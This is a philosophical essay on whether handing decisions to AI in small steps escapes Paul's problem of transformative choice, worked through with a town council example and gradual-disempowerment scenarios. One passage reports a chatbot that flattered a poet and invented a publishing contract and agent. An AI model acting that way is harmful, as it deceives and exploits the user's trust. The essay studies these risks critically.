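# Handing decisions to AI in small steps: does it avoid the problem of transformative choice?

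## The problem of transformative choice and the proposal to take small steps

A transformative choice changes what the chooser cares about, and the chooser cannot know beforehand what the result will be like to live through. The philosopher L. A. Paul made the idea prominent, and her standard example is the decision to have a first child. The problem, she argues, is that nobody can make such a choice rationally by imagining the outcomes and comparing what each would be like for them. Philosophers mostly discuss personal cases, such as parenthood, emigration, religious conversion, and gaining or losing a sense.

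Handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) may raise a similar difficulty. A person or an organisation that lets an AI system take over its decisions may not know what that arrangement is like until it is in place, and may come out with different priorities. The obvious response is to hand over a little, look at the result, take it back if it is bad, and only then hand over more. Whether this escapes Paul's problem or only spreads it over many small decisions depends on exactly how her argument works.

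### Paul's argument

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) describes a childless couple deciding whether to have a child. As guides for prospective parents recommend, they reflect on what having a child would be like for them, compare it with what staying childless would be like, and choose. Paul argues that this procedure is not rational, whichever way they decide.

She measures the procedure against expected value, the usual standard in decision theory. For each act $a$, the chooser lists the possible outcomes $o$, multiplies the value of each by its probability given the act, and adds up:

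$$EV(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, V(o)$$

The rational act is the one with the highest total. Paul does not hold anyone to exact numbers. Rough values will do, and she allows for some ignorance and some mistaken beliefs. The argument then runs, in numbered form:

1. Choosing by expected value requires at least a rough value for each relevant outcome.
2. For someone deciding about parenthood in the ordinary way, the value of having a child depends largely on what it is like for her to have that child.
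3. She cannot know what that is like before she has one.
4. So she cannot rationally give the outcome a value, even a rough one.
5. So she cannot, by this method, rationally choose to have a child, and she cannot rationally choose to remain childless either.
6. Having the child will probably also change her core preferences, so the person who lives with the outcome may judge it differently from the person who chose it.

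The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Paul supports with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what seeing red is like. Beforehand, she cannot tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul says that a person without children is likewise unable to know what having a child will be like for them.

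The move from 3 to 4 relies on more than the ordinary uncertainty of the future. Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance, which don't require probabilities. Maximin picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad, and maximax picks the act whose best outcome is best. But both rules still require values for the outcomes. Paul's example is a traveller who has never tasted Vegemite. He can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as the two possible outcomes, but he has no idea how delicious or how disgusting it would be, and he would need to know that to rank either outcome against marmalade. Even if he guessed the right value, he would have had no grounds for it.

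In *Transformative Choice* (2015), her reply to critics, Paul restates the conclusion as a claim about decisions based on what the outcome would be like for the chooser. Someone who decides on other grounds is not making the mistake, and this limit matters a good deal for institutions. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book on the subject, she accepts that a person could ignore their own point of view and rely on impersonal facts about how people in general respond. But she finds that unsatisfying, because the future in question is the chooser's own.

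Critics have challenged premises 3 and 4, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that raising a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks a good imagination can scale up by degrees from babysitting. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa accept that we can't know what the experience will be like, but deny that this stops us from judging its value. They argue that if everyone who looks into a mystery box comes away pleased and unable to say why, it is reasonable to look. Paul answers that a person who reasons like this is no longer choosing on the basis of what the experience is like, and has replaced her own valuations with other people's. This is a fair defence of her exact claim, but in making it she concedes that there are respectable ways to choose that her argument doesn't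 challenge. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, goes further and doubts that Paul's cases trouble any plausible theory of rational choice, partly because experiences that are strictly unknowable in advance seem to her very rare.

### Epistemic and personal transformation

Premises 3 and 6 describe different changes. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or how she defines herself. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) reserves the term “transformative experience” for experiences that do both, where the new knowledge grows into or brings about the personal change.

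An experience can be new without changing a person's life, as when someone first tastes Vegemite. Chang imagines the reverse, a pill that scrambles the brain and so changes who someone is without any new experience causing the change. She also gives more ordinary cases, such as military training, which may change a cadet because it trains her to kill, however the training feels.

Epistemic and personal transformation also disrupt the expected-value calculation in different ways. With epistemic transformation, the person choosing cannot assign a value to $V(o)$. With personal transformation, they have two value functions, one from before the change and one from after, which may rank the acts in opposite orders. More information does not settle which function should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will one day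 inherit a fortune and foresees that wealth may cost him his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He may know quite accurately what a rich conservative's life is like, but if he becomes one, he will approve of a life he now rejects.

Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves into one weighted function and choosing whatever maximises it. Paul objects that this treats one's future self as a third party and relies on comparisons between selves that may have no clear meaning. The dispute is still open, and it will matter whenever someone has to decide whose standards to use in judging whether a completed handover went well.

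### What would make a handover to AI transformative

Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person or institution used to handle. Most delegation is not transformative in either sense. Someone who lets a program sort her receipts knows well enough what she is getting and will want the same things afterwards.

A larger handover would be epistemically transformative if people could not learn what living under it is like from other users' reports or smaller trials. Suppose a person lets a system choose her work, her reading and the people she meets. She could study its record for months and still not know what it is like to live by its choices. The handover would be personally transformative if it changed what she cares about, for example if she stopped minding whether the choices were hers. Paul's own examples do not include AI, so both applications are inferences from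 her definitions.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is the closest published link. It connects Paul's work with that of Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who wrote about "big decisions" before Paul did. Ji points out that a system may estimate a student's chance of admission or a worker's employability, but these estimates don't settle what it will mean to become the person who lives the predicted future. The danger, according to Ji, is that a score makes a deep uncertainty look like an ordinary one. The paper is about AI that guides people's decisions, and its argument is conceptual, without measurements, so it supports only part of the extension to handing over control. It mentions the "person or group" whose standpoint a choice transforms but doesn't explain in what sense a group has a standpoint.

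### When the chooser is an institution

That gap needs filling, because the handovers that people worry about most are made by companies, governments and whole societies.

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, counts something as an agent if it has states that work as beliefs, states that work as desires, and a capacity to act on them. A court or a firm can meet that test. Pettit, in *Consciousness Incorporated*, likewise holds that when a group organises itself as an agent, a new subject comes into being with its own beliefs, desires and intentions. List grants that groups can be aware in a functional sense, as when an agency is aware of a piece of evidence, but tentatively argues that there is nothing it is like to be one. His argument rests on integrated information theory, which he calls a controversial account of consciousness. He is answering Eric Schwitzgebel, who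 has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* takes up the same dispute and also treats group awareness as much easier to accept than group experience.

If List is right, premise 2 does not apply when the chooser is a town council, and the argument needs something else in place of experience. The members' own experience could fill that role, but a councillor is supposed to vote for what is good for the town, and how the new arrangement will feel to her is a minor consideration. A better candidate is the knowledge an institution gains only by running an arrangement, such as which complaints still reach a councillor, who still reads the accounts, and how long an error goes unnoticed. This ignorance is less severe than Mary's, because a neighbouring town that has tried the same system can give useful evidence on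 all these points, whereas no report can convey what something tastes like. Paul finds deciding on impersonal facts an unsatisfying way out of the problem for a would-be parent, but a council ought to decide that way.

The idea of core preferences applies more easily to institutions. A council has standing priorities, habits of weighing one service against another, and a working idea of what a good budget looks like. On List's definition, these count as its desires if they function as desires, and they can change. Chang points out that events in the world can transform an agent even if what they feel like plays no part, so a council's core preferences could change without any collective experience. For institutions, then, the epistemic part of Paul's problem becomes close to ordinary uncertainty, while the personal part remains as a change in the standards by which the institution judges.

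This extension is contestable. A strict reader of Paul can say that without a first-person point of view only preference change is left, which is an older puzzle than hers. Schwitzgebel's side can say that the extension concedes too much. A society is also a harder case than a council. List counts organised collectives as agents, and he denies that the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket form one. A state may qualify. But a population whose members each adopt AI for their own reasons may have no single set of beliefs and desires, in which case it is unclear whether there is any chooser who could be rational or irrational.

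### The proposal, and a council that follows it

The proposal to take small steps replaces one large handover with a chain, a series of delegations in which each starts from the state the last one left. Every step must meet three conditions:

- (a) It is small enough to evaluate. The chooser can put a rough value on the next state from what it already knows.
- (b) It is reversible, meaning that the chooser can undo it at an acceptable cost within a stated time.
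- (c) It is informative. Living with the result teaches the chooser something about what the next step would be like.

Each condition responds to part of Paul's argument. Condition (a) supplies the missing value for $V(o)$. Condition (c) does the same at each later step, since each new state becomes the familiar experience from which the chooser projects to the next. Condition (b) lowers the stakes. Paul gives this some support when she writes that if a new experience is easy to undo, one can just try it and move on. But she also warns that some choices only seem reversible, because a person can undo the action while its effect on her stays. A council, for example, can cancel a contract in an afternoon, but it may not regain the judgement it had before.

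The exchange between Harman and Paul bears on condition (c). Paul replied to Harman that someone who had already raised a sibling may indeed have known what parenthood is like, because she had gone through the transforming experience earlier. An advocate of small steps can welcome this reply, since it implies that with enough preparation the last step holds no surprise. But it also suggests that the transformation happened along the way, when nobody was deciding whether to be transformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in love, where coffee leads to dinner and dinner to decades together, with no single step that transforms anyone. It raises the question of whether each step could be rational when the leap would not be, and leaves it open.

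For example, a town council might hand control of its annual budget to an AI system in ten steps. Before each step, the council would review how the last one went, satisfy itself that it could go back within the year, and vote.

| Step | What the AI system does | What the council still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarises residents' submissions | Reads the summary and writes the budget |
| 2 | Ranks the departments' spending requests | Decides on each request |
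| 3 | Drafts the lines for parks and libraries | Writes all the other lines |
| 4 | Drafts the whole budget | Debates and amends it line by line |
| 5 | Recommends for or against each amendment | Votes on the amendments |
| 6 | Revises its draft after a general debate | Votes once, on the whole draft |
| 7 | Issues a draft that takes effect unless a majority objects | Objects or lets it pass |
| 8 | Moves money between lines in emergencies | Reviews the transfers afterwards |
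| 9 | Moves money at any time, up to a limit | Sets the limit |
| 10 | Amends the budget all year without a vote | Keeps the power to end the arrangement |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as always relative to who holds it and at what level. On this view, the council at step 10 still controls whether the system runs at all, but no longer controls what the town spends on libraries.

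There are two ways to check on such a chain. Step-by-step evaluation compares each new state only with the one just before it: step 7 with step 6, step 8 with step 7. Whole-chain evaluation compares the present or final state with the state before the first step. Under one condition the two must agree. Write $s_0$ for the state before step 1 and $s_{10}$ for the state after step 10. If the council uses the same value function $V$ throughout and measures every difference correctly, then

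$$V(s_{10}) - V(s_0) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \left[ V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1}) \right]$$

and ten real improvements add up to one large improvement. The agreement fails if the council overlooks losses too small to notice at any one step, as in the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. It also fails if $V$ changes on the way. Ten approvals by ten slightly different standards are compatible with a final state that is worse than the first by the council's starting standards, the values and priorities it held before step 1.

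Several writers on AI risk describe similar chains on a far larger scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI systems that start by composing emails and handling administrative tasks. Through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", people end up as passengers in an economy they do not manage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes accumulated delegation, in which each transfer of a decision could be reasonable, but together the transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes humans losing influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any seizure of power. These are scenarios, and none shows that careful steps must end this way, but the decision-makers in them, like the council, could defend every step they took.

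The council had good reasons for each of its ten votes, but it has never voted on whether an AI system should run the town's finances. Does approving every step amount to choosing the result?

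## The case for small steps, and the objection that they become drifting

A council that resolves to go one step at a time has already decided how it will decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this a second-order decision, and he and Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such decisions together in 1999. Her work supports both sides here, because she recommended small steps but also gave the name "drifting" to what happens when they lead someone into a life they never decided on.

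### A decision about how to decide

People often dislike weighing every choice on the spot, and they know they make mistakes when they try. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, lists the ways they avoid it: rules, presumptions, standards, routines, small steps, picking at random, delegation and mental shortcuts. He compares these by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time, money, worry and blame involved in reaching a conclusion. Error costs depend on the number, size and kind of mistakes a strategy produces. A sensible chooser keeps the sum of the two low, though Sunstein warns that no single scale measures both.

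The strategies also differ in when they require work. A rule takes a lot of thought beforehand and little afterwards. Delegation may take little thought beforehand, but someone else then has to decide. Small steps take comparatively little thought at either time, because little depends on each one. For example, Jane lives with Robert before she decides whether to marry him, and a common-law judge settles the case in front of her and leaves the larger principle for later cases.

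Sunstein does not think any of these is best in general. Rules suit a chooser who faces many similar decisions, needs to plan ahead, and trusts itself to write a good rule. Full delegation suits one who lacks information or has reason to avoid responsibility, and can find a trustworthy delegate. Small steps suit a chooser who lacks reliable information, reasonably fears consequences it can't foresee, and can still turn back. They make even more sense when circumstances are changing quickly or the decision is unlikely to come up again.

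A council in its first year with an AI budget system closely fits the description of the small-steps chooser. It cannot write a good rule for a system it has never used, and it does not yet know whether this delegate deserves trust. Steps 1 to 3 of the chain would give it evidence about that. Sunstein also notes that a delegator can keep a delegate as an adviser without giving it the final say, which is roughly what the council does until step 7.

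Sunstein also offers some experimental support. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to solve the problems of a simulated region, where they could improve the care of cattle, immunise children or drill more wells. Most participants eventually caused a calamity because they did not see how one intervention affected everything else. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps. This supports taking small steps, but less strongly than it first appears, because by Sunstein's account the successful participants could also see several steps ahead, and that foresight may explain much of their success. A council that takes small steps without looking ahead may not do as well.

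Sunstein complicates the case for small steps in two ways. He says that taking small steps can itself be a way of delegating the larger question to one's future self. This is sensible if the future self will know more, but he lists distrust of that self among the drawbacks. He also says that steps which are each rational can add up to harm, as with cigarettes or weekend gambling. His remedy is a rule or a presumption, such as never gambling. A council that follows his theory would therefore begin with small steps but might later have to stop relying on them.

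### Testing the waters and clipping the hedge

Psychologists have described much the same strategies in private life. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions* is an interview with Shahar Hechtlinger, who studies decisions such as emigrating, becoming a parent or exposing wrongdoing at an institution. She considers anything that brings a person to a point of no return transformative. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* describes the framework she and her colleagues propose for such decisions.

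Testing the waters means taking small, reversible steps before committing fully. Hedge clipping means moving forward in increments while limiting one's exposure to harm, as when an emigrant secures housing before leaving. The two overlap, but a trial preserves the option of turning back, while hedge clipping only makes it safer to continue. The council tests the waters if it lets the system draft the lines for parks and libraries for one year. It clips the hedge if it caps the sums that the system can move at step 9, but the cap would not help it return to step 4.

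The Max Planck Society describes the framework's contribution as theoretical, so both strategies are best read as proposals about how people can decide well, not as results from trials that compared people who tested the waters with people who committed all at once. Even good evidence that many emigrants use these strategies would not show whether those emigrants chose better.

The framework also includes learning from people who have already faced the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with this, raised by the philosopher Sarah Moss. If half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who can't rule out belonging to the second group doesn't know whether her own chance is one half. A council that asks a neighbouring town about its system has the same problem, since the neighbour may have kept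 a strong finance department while the council has cut its own. A trial at home avoids this problem, which is another reason to take a small step even when reports from elsewhere are good.

### Growing into a value

The discussion so far treats small steps as a way of gathering information. In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard makes the deeper claim that people acquire new values through a long process, so it is a mistake to picture the change as a single leap. Thomason (2019) sets out the book's argument in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*.

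If Paul is right, choosing to have a child looks like walking off a cliff. Callard answers that prospective parents prepare gradually. They imagine parenthood, read about it, and watch other people's children with an eye to what having their own would be like. They may at some point say "let's go for it", but that moment comes in the middle of a longer process and does not transform them all at once. She concludes that large transformations can be rational, although the framework of decision-making does not capture how.

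Callard replaces it with what she calls proleptic reasons. Someone acts on a proleptic reason when she acts for the sake of a good that she knows she only partly understands. Suppose a woman wants to become a person who loves yoga, but can't yet feel what devotees feel. Her reason for going to class has to appeal to the person she is now, who may simply want to relax, and also reflect the person she is trying to become. Callard distinguishes this from pretending, because the aspirant is trying to appreciate yoga, while the pretender acts as though she already does.

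This would help the council a good deal. Paul's argument requires a person to assign the outcome a value before choosing, and Callard's aspirant has only a provisional value, which she expects to correct. On this view, the council at step 1 needs only a rough idea of a well-run AI budget, good enough to make step 2 worth trying, and a willingness to find out that the idea was poor. But Callard accepts Paul's narrower claim that a person can't rationally make the leap by comparing outcomes in advance. She denies that people who change themselves well are doing that.

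Amy Kind replies to Paul that a good imagination can scale up from babysitting to parenthood, which treats the difference between imagining the two as one of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some evidence that people reason from what they know to what they don't. In Zimmerman and Ullman's work on how people model uncertainty, someone who comes across a yellow grape for the first time can judge it from green and red ones.

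If Kind is right, small steps help because each one leaves less to imagine. A council that has seen the system draft the budget lines for parks and libraries can picture it drafting the whole budget far better than it could have before step 1. But people can still miss details. Nomy Arpaly, who shares Kind's view that the trouble lies in our imaginations, remarks that most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Councillors could picture step 10 vividly and still miss that department heads would stop explaining their requests to them. Arpaly adds that people overestimate how well they imagine things, and so ignore testimony that would have corrected them. Living through a step corrects such mistakes, but only those that have shown up by then.

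### Coffee, dinner and decades

Paul's own example of gradual change is love. A couple goes from coffee to dinner to decades together, and at each step they can imagine the next well enough, as Kind would expect. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they look back at the end and realise that they could not have imagined such a bond when they met. Their preferences, plans and way of approaching life have all changed.

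Small steps let a couple know roughly what each decision involves, but not what the whole relationship will be like. After coffee, they can know roughly what dinner will be like, even if over coffee they had no idea what their thirtieth year together would be like. And although they can leave at every stage, they can't necessarily return to where they began. According to the entry, ending a long relationship is itself transformative, particularly for someone whose identity has come to revolve around the other person.

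Falling in love this way is not irrational. No one in the example took a step she had reason to regret, and many people would say that love ought to happen like this. But choosing coffee, then dinner, and then everything else may not amount to choosing the life the couple ended up with. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why casting ten votes would amount to choosing the final result.

### Opting, converting and drifting

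The vocabulary for this comes from Ullmann-Margalit, who thought that ordinary decision theory works for middle-sized decisions, much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects, but fails for very small and very big decisions. A person facing identical sweets in a bowl, for example, has no reason to prefer one, so she just picks. Ullmann-Margalit called making the big decisions opting. She published an early version of this account in *Opting* (1985), two decades before *Big Decisions* (2006).

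Opting has four features:

- It is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires at their core.
- It is irrevocable, or can be undone only at a prohibitive cost.
- The person is aware of what she is facing.
- The option she rejects keeps a "shadow presence" in her life, and she may go on measuring her life against it.

One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved. She distinguishes opting from ordinary changes of mind because it alters how a person assigns value. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, quotes her later paper's description of opting as "a gamble on one's future self".

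The awareness in opting consists of two beliefs, and removing one or the other gives the two neighbouring cases.

| | Believes there is a genuine choice to make | Believes it will change their core and cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes |
| Converting | No | Yes |
| Drifting | Yes | No |

A convert knows that her life is about to change but feels that there is no other way, while a drifter knows that she is making decisions but never sees any of them as big. The drifter realizes only in retrospect that a series of small steps settled the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described how people can become locked into a career or a marriage by committing a little more at each step, without ever making a definite decision. They also cited a study which found that lawbreakers often arrive at their careers in the same way.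 These observational reports show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. Ullmann-Margalit also contrasts two fictional characters, Effi Briest, who drifts into a brief affair with catastrophic results, and Anna Karenina, who seems to opt for hers.

The council in the example fits the definition of drifting almost exactly. It knows that it is deciding, since it votes ten times, and it believes each time that the matter is small and reversible. If the result changes its priorities and proves very hard to undo, it has drifted. Ullmann-Margalit would not have used this case, because she restricted opting to personal life and excluded decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Still, a council can hold or lack the two beliefs in the table, at least in List's functional sense of belief, and the ten votes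 also change the council itself.

Ullmann-Margalit also recommends small steps as a reasonable way to handle opting. A scholar offered a chair in a country she has never visited might teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and only then decide. Breaking up the decision softens the two features that weigh most heavily on her, the sudden break and the lack of a way back. Ullmann-Margalit says that by the end the scholar will probably no longer see it as a case of opting. But a drifter doesn't see her situation as a case of opting either, which raises the question of how taking small steps differs from drifting.

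The scholar differs from the drifter because she knew from the first term that the question was whether to emigrate, and she designed each visit to help her answer it. Ullmann-Margalit describes the strategy as a *conscious* attempt to cut a big decision down to size. The scholar still makes a final decision about the chair, with far better information than she had at the start. The drifter never had a big decision in view. An observer who watched only the individual steps might see no difference between the scholar and the drifter.

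Ullmann-Margalit thinks that one can sometimes accuse a drifter of self-deception, if an informed spectator would say that the situation calls for opting. She also speculates that people who find a big decision unbearable may arrange for one option to look inevitable, so that choosing it feels more like conversion. In a chain of delegations, the council might do both, drifting as far as step 7 and then telling itself at step 8 that every modern town works like this and that there is no real alternative.

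### When an AI system supplies the next step

Ullmann-Margalit's drifters mostly come up with their own next steps. Ji asks what happens when an AI system proposes those steps, and calls a process an "illusion of opting" if it looks like a big decision but weakens people's ability to make one.

Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts and showed them to a chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot went from praising the poems to promising him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and naming a place where he would meet an agent. Neither the contract nor the agent existed. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji grants that the case is extreme, and it also involves deception, which drifting does not require. Ji's other example is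 closer to drifting because nobody is deceived. A student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI is also changing the entry-level jobs that the degree was supposed to lead to, which makes her path less certain.

Ji describes AI-mediated drift, in which rankings, recommendations, institutional momentum and a lack of visible alternatives move people along a path while the movement still looks voluntary. An outsider sees someone accept a recommendation, or fail to appeal against it, and counts that as a decision. Step 7 of the council's chain makes this a formal rule by treating silence as approval, so a tired or divided council would leave the same record as a satisfied one.

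Ji uses two of Ullmann-Margalit's terms more loosely than she does. Ji describes conversion as coercion, but Ullmann-Margalit's converts feel compelled even though nobody need be forcing them. Ji also describes drifting as inertia and procedural momentum, but Ullmann-Margalit's drifters make decisions and know it. Her version is more troubling for the council because it means the council could drift even if it held a proper vote at every step. Ji explains more clearly than Ullmann-Margalit that the distinction concerns how a person enters a future, not how good that future is, so someone may be satisfied with a life she drifted into or find one she opted for painful.

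Satisfaction can't settle the question, as a story in a note to *Big Decisions* shows. A man put off having children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Before the change he did not want the preferences he later had, and afterwards he was glad to have them. His happiness shows that he likes his new life, but not whether his earlier self chose well. Similarly, a council that says it is pleased at step 10 hasn't shown that it chose well in getting there.

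### Can the council say that it was aspiring?

Callard's account gives the council its best defence. If people can rationally grow into values they didn't start with, a council that changed its priorities over ten steps may have been learning what a good budget is. Whether it was depends on what it was aiming at during those steps.

Two councils could cast the same ten votes. The first wants to make the budget responsive to residents who never attend meetings, but has only a rough idea of what that would involve. After step 1, it asks whether the summaries include short, angry comments as well as long, careful ones. After step 3, it finds that the libraries got what residents had asked for and that the poorest ward had asked for nothing, and it concludes that its idea of responsiveness was too simple. The second council asks each year whether the last step saved time and caused no trouble,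 finds that it did, and takes the next one.

Both councils take small steps and respond to evidence. But the aspiring council can be disappointed by a step that went smoothly, because it is trying to learn about a good it doesn't yet fully understand. The drifting council pursues convenience, which it already understands as well as it needs to. It acquires no new value by doing so, and if its priorities change along the way, the change is a side effect.

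Thomason argues that aspiring and pretending can be hard to tell apart, even for the person doing it, which is a difficulty for anyone who relies heavily on this contrast. Someone in her third month of yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and people face social pressure to have approved aspirations. A council also has an incentive to claim approved aspirations. "We wanted to hear from more residents" looks better in the minutes than "we were short of staff", and councillors may come to believe the better-looking reason.

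Thomason also describes a case that falls between the two. She imagines getting up early to exercise because no other time is free. Soon she wakes early anyway, finds that it helps her work, and is surprised when somebody calls her a morning person. She can explain what is good about mornings, but she never set out to become someone who likes them. Similarly, a council might bring in summaries because two clerks have left, find that its meetings now have time for real debate, and come to value that. If aspiration requires conscious effort and a sense of progress, this council was not aspiring, although nothing has gone wrong. Thomason worries that the more of these requirements Callard adds to keep aspiration distinct, the fewer actual transformations her account will cover.

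The worry is fair, but it is less serious here than it is for Callard. She wants to explain how people in general acquire their values, so it matters to her if most people acquire them as the morning person did. The council needs to know only whether its own series of steps counts as chosen. The morning person seems to have changed for the better without choosing to. That is fine for a habit of rising early, but much harder to accept for control of a town's money, because the residents who live with the result are entitled to ask who decided on it.

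### What makes a series count as chosen

A series of steps can be chosen without a single moment of decision. Callard points out that people often discover they have been aspiring for some time, for example to be less spiteful in a relationship, and that the effort was still their own. Choosing the series also doesn't require knowing what the end will be like, since the visiting scholar didn't know that either. Unlike the drifter, she was aware of the big question while she could still answer no.

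One person can keep this awareness private and half-formed. A council's half-formed aim exists only in the minds of its members, who may have nine different aims and who change with elections. So the council has to ask on the record whether it is prepared to have an AI system run the town's finances, and what that would be for. Ideally it does this before step 1. It should do so no later than step 6, because from step 7 onwards the council can go further without a majority ever saying yes.

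The aim has to be one that a step could fail to serve even if it goes smoothly. Otherwise every review will pass and show only that nothing broke. The aim can change. Ben-Menahem argues, against Ullmann-Margalit, that people can rationally criticise even their deepest norms, much as scientists revise a theory when its consequences turn out badly. She concedes that calling a result bad is already a value judgement. But a council that revises its aim openly and records why can at least tell whether it changed the aim because of something it learned or because it lost track of what it wanted.

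The rejected course also has to stay in view. Someone who opts naturally remains aware of the life they didn't choose, but someone who drifts doesn't, because they never turned anything down. Institutions can create that awareness deliberately. Ji recommends lasting records of the assumptions behind a system's advice, and designs that keep the alternatives visible before a commitment becomes irreversible. The council could do this simply by having each review describe how the town would make its budget if it had stopped at step 3.

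Finally, somebody has to commit to the result. Chang distinguishes transformations that happen to us from those we bring about by committing ourselves, as when a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her comfortable life to volunteer in a war zone. Her theory that such commitments create new reasons is controversial, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. A council that approves ten steps one at a time never commits to an AI-run budget, as it would by voting for that budget as a whole, even if it then introduced it in the same ten steps.

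Such a vote brings back some of the difficulty that small steps were meant to remove, because the council must now make one big decision. It is better placed than Paul's childless couple, since it has lived with several of the steps and seen their effects. But the councillors who vote after step 6 have also spent years reading the system's summaries and working from its drafts, and they will judge the steps as a whole partly by preferences that this work has shaped.

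## Chains in which every step looks acceptable and the end does not

A council that ends up with an arrangement it would once have rejected may have changed its mind along the way. But someone whose preferences stay the same, and who knows exactly what each step will be like, can also take a series of steps that each look worthwhile and end up worse off than when they started. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using examples about sand, cigarettes and electric shocks.

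### The heap

The sorites is the simplest case. Luke Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, gives it in roughly this form:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand form a heap.
2. For any number $n$, if $n$ grains form a heap, then $n-1$ grains form a heap.
3. So five grains form a heap.

Applying premise 2 over and over, 9,995 times in all, leads from the first line to the last. Five grains plainly don't form a heap, so premise 2, which philosophers call a tolerance principle, must be false. But rejecting it is uncomfortable. If $H(n)$ means that $n$ grains form a heap, then in ordinary logic anyone who denies premise 2 has to accept

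$$\exists n\,[H(n) \wedge \neg H(n-1)]$$

If premise 2 is false, some number of grains forms a heap although one grain fewer would not. Nobody can name that number, and it seems absurd that any particular grain could make the difference. Elson describes two responses. Some philosophers think that there is a sharp boundary but that we don't, and perhaps can't, know where it is. Others think that how people use the word "heap" has never fixed a boundary, so premise 2 fails somewhere but it is indeterminate where. Both camps agree that premise 2 is false, but neither can stop it from seeming true.

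The same argument can be made about step 9 of the council's chain. Suppose the town has a budget of £40 million, and the system may move up to £10,000 between lines without asking. The council clearly still controls the town's spending. Raising the limit by £100 could hardly end that control, and neither could raising it by another £100. By the same reasoning, the council would still be in control when the limit equalled the whole budget, which is false. Someone looking at a borderline heap can decline to say whether it is a heap, but the council has to vote on this year's limit. This makes its case practical in Elson's sense, which means that the person has to act on the answer.

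Most of the council's ten steps are much larger changes than adding or removing a grain of sand in the sorites paradox. Nobody would overlook step 7, for example, when silence starts to count as approval. The paradox applies better to the many small adjustments within and between the formal steps, such as a slightly higher limit or a slightly shorter debate. It also leaves out that people would keep making these adjustments because each one brings some benefit.

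### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little between one setting and the next that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may stay where he is or advance by one setting, and each advance earns him $10,000. He can never turn the dial back. At the start of each week, though, he may try out and compare different settings before the dial returns to its place. White (2015) quotes the case at length in *The Problem of Self-Torture*.

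By setting 1,000 he has $10 million, and he is in enough pain that he would hand back all of it to turn the device off. White notes that the pain need not be very intense at any one moment, since it will last for the rest of his life. Writing $a \succ b$ for "he prefers $a$ to $b$", his preferences are:

$$1 \succ 0,\quad 2 \succ 1,\quad \dots,\quad 1000 \succ 999,\quad \text{and yet}\quad 0 \succ 1000$$

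Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If his were transitive, the first thousand of these preferences would imply that he prefers 1,000 to 0, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are therefore circular, and no utility function can represent them, because it would have to rise at every setting and still end lower than it started.

Such preferences are irrational under standard decision theory. This is puzzling because each one looks sensible, and people often have preferences like these. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore describes a smoker who would always rather quit after one last cigarette than before it, but would also rather quit now than never. He also imagines a government authority that always prefers to order one fewer citizen to cut carbon emissions, but would rather order everyone to do so than no one.

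The self-torturer does not have Paul's problem. He can sample setting 1,000 before he accepts setting 1, so he can find out what the worst outcome feels like. His preferences also stay fixed, so no later self disagrees with an earlier one. A council that could try out step 10 for a week, and whose priorities never changed, could still accept every step and reach an outcome it finds unacceptable. The sum that made step-by-step and whole-chain evaluation agree used a single value function $V$. If the council's preferences are circular, no such function exists.

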